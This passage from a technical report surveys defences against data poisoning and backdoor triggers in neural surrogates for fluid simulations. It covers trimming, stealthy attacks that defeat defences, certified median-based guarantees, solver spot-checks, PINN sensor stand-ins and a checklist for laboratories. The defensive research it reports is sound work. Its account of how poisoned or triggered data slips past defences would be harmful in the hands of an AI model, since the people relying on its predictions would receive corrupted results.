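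A trigger makes false examples harder to remove by trimming, because the network can learn the right answer for clean inputs and the wrong one for marked inputs. In Liu and Liang's test with a fivefold change in viscosity, 40% of the data altered and a bump of height 0.2, the FNO's error was 0.008 on clean inputs, and its predictions on marked inputs were 0.010 from the wrong flow. Errors this similar would give trimming little basis for separating the false examples from the clean ones. With only 5% of the data altered, the figures were 0.007 and 0.035, so trimming might find some of the false examples. These are errors on test flows, and the errors during training could be more alike.

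Trimming could even discard genuine examples instead of false ones. In McShannon and Dietrich's tests on Burgers' equation, networks more easily fitted the smoother flows at higher viscosity. If false flows are easier to fit, the examples with the largest errors may be genuine flows with sharp fronts or small eddies, which the surrogate most needs to learn.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, show the same weakness on tabular data about loans, heart disease, house prices and electricity use. Their attack balances damaging the model against keeping the false points close to the genuine ones. They tested it against TRIM and several other defences, on linear models and neural networks. When the attack put most weight on staying hidden, predictions were worse with most of the defences than with none, because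 the defences discarded genuine data.

Defences of this kind usually worked against a few false points but failed against many. In one artificial example, TRIM began to miss false points when they made up about 24% of the data, even though Carnerero-Cano and colleagues had given it the exact number. At that proportion, the false points had pulled the model so far towards them that genuine points could have larger errors than false ones.

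The BayesClean defence estimates a range of uncertainty around each of the model's predictions and rejects data points that lie too far outside it. It can be used without knowing how many points are false. When false points made up more than 20–30% of the data, it did better than most of the defences it was compared with. But it relies on Bayesian linear regression, which predicts one number from a short list of inputs, and adapting it to a whole flow field would take further work.

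Another method in the comparison, DUTI, suits a simulation laboratory better. It finds the training points that most increase the model's error on a small set of trusted examples. It generally performed well, though poorly on the house-price data. Most organisations have trouble obtaining examples they can fully trust, but a laboratory can create them by rerunning its solver. However, the trusted set would have to include inputs with the trigger to expose a backdoor.

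### Guarantees against a limited number of false examples

Certified defences mathematically guarantee that a prediction will stay within certain limits if an attacker alters no more than a given number of training examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, obtained such guarantees for regression by training many models on separate parts of the data and taking the median of their predictions. An attacker would have to change many of the models to control the median, whereas changing just one could shift an average by any amount.

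Imagine a laboratory that divides 1,000 simulations by sample number into 101 groups of about ten and trains a surrogate on each. For a new wing, 90 of the surrogates predict a drag coefficient below 0.030. The median is the 51st value in order, so it stays below 0.030 unless at least 40 of those 90 predictions rise above it. Each altered simulation affects only one surrogate. The guarantee therefore holds against any attack on up to

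90 − 51 = 39

simulations, or 3.9% of the archive, however the attacker alters them.

The guarantee reduces accuracy, since each surrogate learns from only ten simulations. It also becomes impossible against large attacks. To withstand 300 altered simulations out of 1,000, the laboratory would need at least 601 groups, with fewer than two simulations in each on average. In experiments, Hammoudeh and Lowd guaranteed the accuracy of up to 50% of predictions when 1% of the training set was false, and up to 30% when 4% was.

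The method is easier to use for a single number such as drag than for a flow field. A laboratory could take the median separately at every grid point, and each value would keep its guarantee, but the combined field would generally not conserve mass, even if every surrogate's prediction did. Projecting it onto the nearest mass-conserving field would change the values, so the original limits would no longer apply.

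Other certified defences keep a single model and calculate how far an attack could change it. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) does this by storing an upper and a lower limit for every weight and widening the limits at each training step. In a simplified version, each batch has b examples, of which the attacker can alter n, and each altered example can change the gradient by at most g. With a learning rate of η, the uncertainty in a weight after T steps is

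ηngT / b

or more, because uncertain weights also make later gradients uncertain. This explains why useful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer passes through the data. The calculation typically less than doubled the training time. But Liu and Liang's FNO for Burgers' equation trained for about 4,800 steps with 40% of its data altered, and limits for such a long run would probably be too wide to be useful.

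Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, removed this looseness by writing the attack, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Solving it finds the exact worst-case attack for fixed starting weights and a fixed order of examples. This takes so much computation that they achieved exact results only for small linear models. Methods that train on separate parts of the data can handle larger models, according to *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024). As of December 2026, nobody appears to have applied any certified defence against poisoning to a neural operator or another flow surrogate.

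The NSA and its partners suggest a simpler, related method of combining several different models so that poisoned data may affect only some of them. NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend comparing models trained on different data sets and investigating any that disagree, but warn that the extra work may not be practical where the risk is low. In fluid dynamics, the data sets should come from separately configured solvers, so that they don't share an error.

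### Checking the finished model

After training, a laboratory can substitute the model's predictions into the governing equations, using the intended constants, and calculate the residual. For a PINN, searching for the coefficient value that minimises the residual works better than checking the residual at one value. Neither check takes much computation, but both would miss a backdoor unless a test input contained the trigger.

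A laboratory can check a model independently by comparing its predictions with published benchmarks. McShannon and Dietrich used the benchmark of Ghia and colleagues to test a network for cavity flow that had been trained at the wrong Reynolds number, 150 instead of 100. Its errors were roughly 10% in horizontal velocity and 33% in vertical velocity, about 2 and 1.7 times the clean network's 4.8% and 19.7%. An error of 10% in horizontal velocity would look suspicious only to someone who knew how accurate a clean network usually is. Benchmarks also cover few flows, and an attacker can look them up and make sure the model matches them.

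The NSA and its partners advise users to track a model's accuracy over time. They suggest that slow changes usually come from drift, a gradual shift in the incoming data, while sudden changes are more likely to indicate an attack. This rule would not work well for the attacks in the earlier sections. A surrogate trained at the wrong viscosity is wrong from the start, so its accuracy does not change, and a backdoored one stays accurate until someone uses the trigger.

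Users who download a trained model can't inspect or recompute its training data unless the developers publish them. The NSA and its partners recommend asking developers to certify that the data contained nothing they knew to be compromised. NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend file formats that hold only the model's weights, because other formats can carry malicious code that runs when someone opens the file. Neither measure shows that the model's predictions are correct.

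### Keeping a solver in reserve

A solver can also check a random 1% of predictions while the surrogate is in use. With the figures from Li and colleagues, the average prediction would then take 0.005 + 0.01 × 2.2 = 0.027 seconds, still about 80 times faster than using the solver alone.

Random checks work well against errors that affect many predictions, but poorly against a backdoor. If the laboratory checks a random 1% of predictions and an attacker uses the trigger once, the chance of catching it is 1%. The attacker would have to use the trigger about 300 times before that chance reached 95%. Rerunning 300 randomly chosen simulations from the training data would probably find an attack on 1% of the data before anyone used the model.

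It is therefore better to choose checks based on what the prediction will be used for. A design team can rerun the solver for every shape it plans to build, and for a random sample of the shapes the surrogate rejected, in case some of them are good. A solver that takes an hour is too slow for live monitoring, but operators could compute reference cases in advance, or switch to a cautious operating mode when the surrogate's predictions conflict with other evidence.

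The team needs to protect the solver as carefully as the training data. It should keep a signed copy of the program and the intended constants where the people and accounts that manage the archive can't change them. It should also practise working without the surrogate so that staff remember how to run the fallback.

### A physics-informed stand-in for a sensor

A trained flow model can serve as a fallback when measurements are false. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Securing Water Distribution Systems* (Falas, Konstantinou and Michael, 2020) proposes using a PINN to replace a compromised sensor. In the paper's scenario, a controller adjusts a pump according to the water velocity reported by a sensor, and an attacker falsifies those readings. Once a separate detector identifies the attack, the controller ignores the sensor and uses the PINN's prediction of the velocity at the same place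 and time.

The test used a simulated flow past a cylinder at a Reynolds number of 100, not a real water network. The PINN had seven hidden layers of 20 neurons and trained on 70% of the data from part of the channel. On the rest, its predictions differed from the solver's by about 0.55% for the velocity along the channel and 4.3% for the velocity across it.

The test measured accuracy at 2,087 positions over all 200 stored times, so the PINN probably had to fill in missing positions rather than predict later flow. A real stand-in for a simulation would have to make accurate predictions beyond the training period. If a model's vortex-shedding rate were off by 1%, it would place each vortex on the wrong side of the cylinder's wake after 50 cycles. Falas and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish how long the predictions would stay accurate.

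Their method also depends on the detector, which they assumed was already in place, and it can't distinguish an attack from a broken sensor. The PINN predicts the flow under normal conditions, so it could mislead the controller if the flow really had changed. If someone had poisoned its training, switching to it would replace one set of false readings with another. Before an emergency, a laboratory should use the methods above to check any model intended for this role.

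### What to do first

For a laboratory that produces its own simulations, a sensible order is:

1. Record the intended physical constants, sign the record, and store it where nobody who can edit the archive can change it. This takes minutes, and reruns and residual checks give the wrong result without it.
2. Rerun one simulation at those constants, then a random sample as large as the budget allows. The first rerun can expose a wrong setting that affects the whole archive, and 59 give a 95% chance of finding an attack on 5% of it.
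3. Sign a record for each training pair, and have the training program check it. This should come after the first reruns, because a signature preserves errors as faithfully as correct data. Later additions to the archive need reruns of their own.
4. Use a solver with independently stored settings to check any prediction that could endanger people or waste a lot of money. It can catch errors that the sample missed, whatever caused them.
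5. Test the finished model against benchmarks and, for a PINN, search for its coefficient. These tests are quick and also find honest mistakes, but they can miss backdoors.
6. Add trimming or a certified defence only if the earlier steps leave a serious risk. Trimming can discard good data, certified defences can reduce accuracy or give limits too wide to use, and neither has a record of success on flow fields.

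Someone who receives only a trained model has to start with the fourth step. For measured data, checks against independent instruments have to replace reruns and deserve the same priority.
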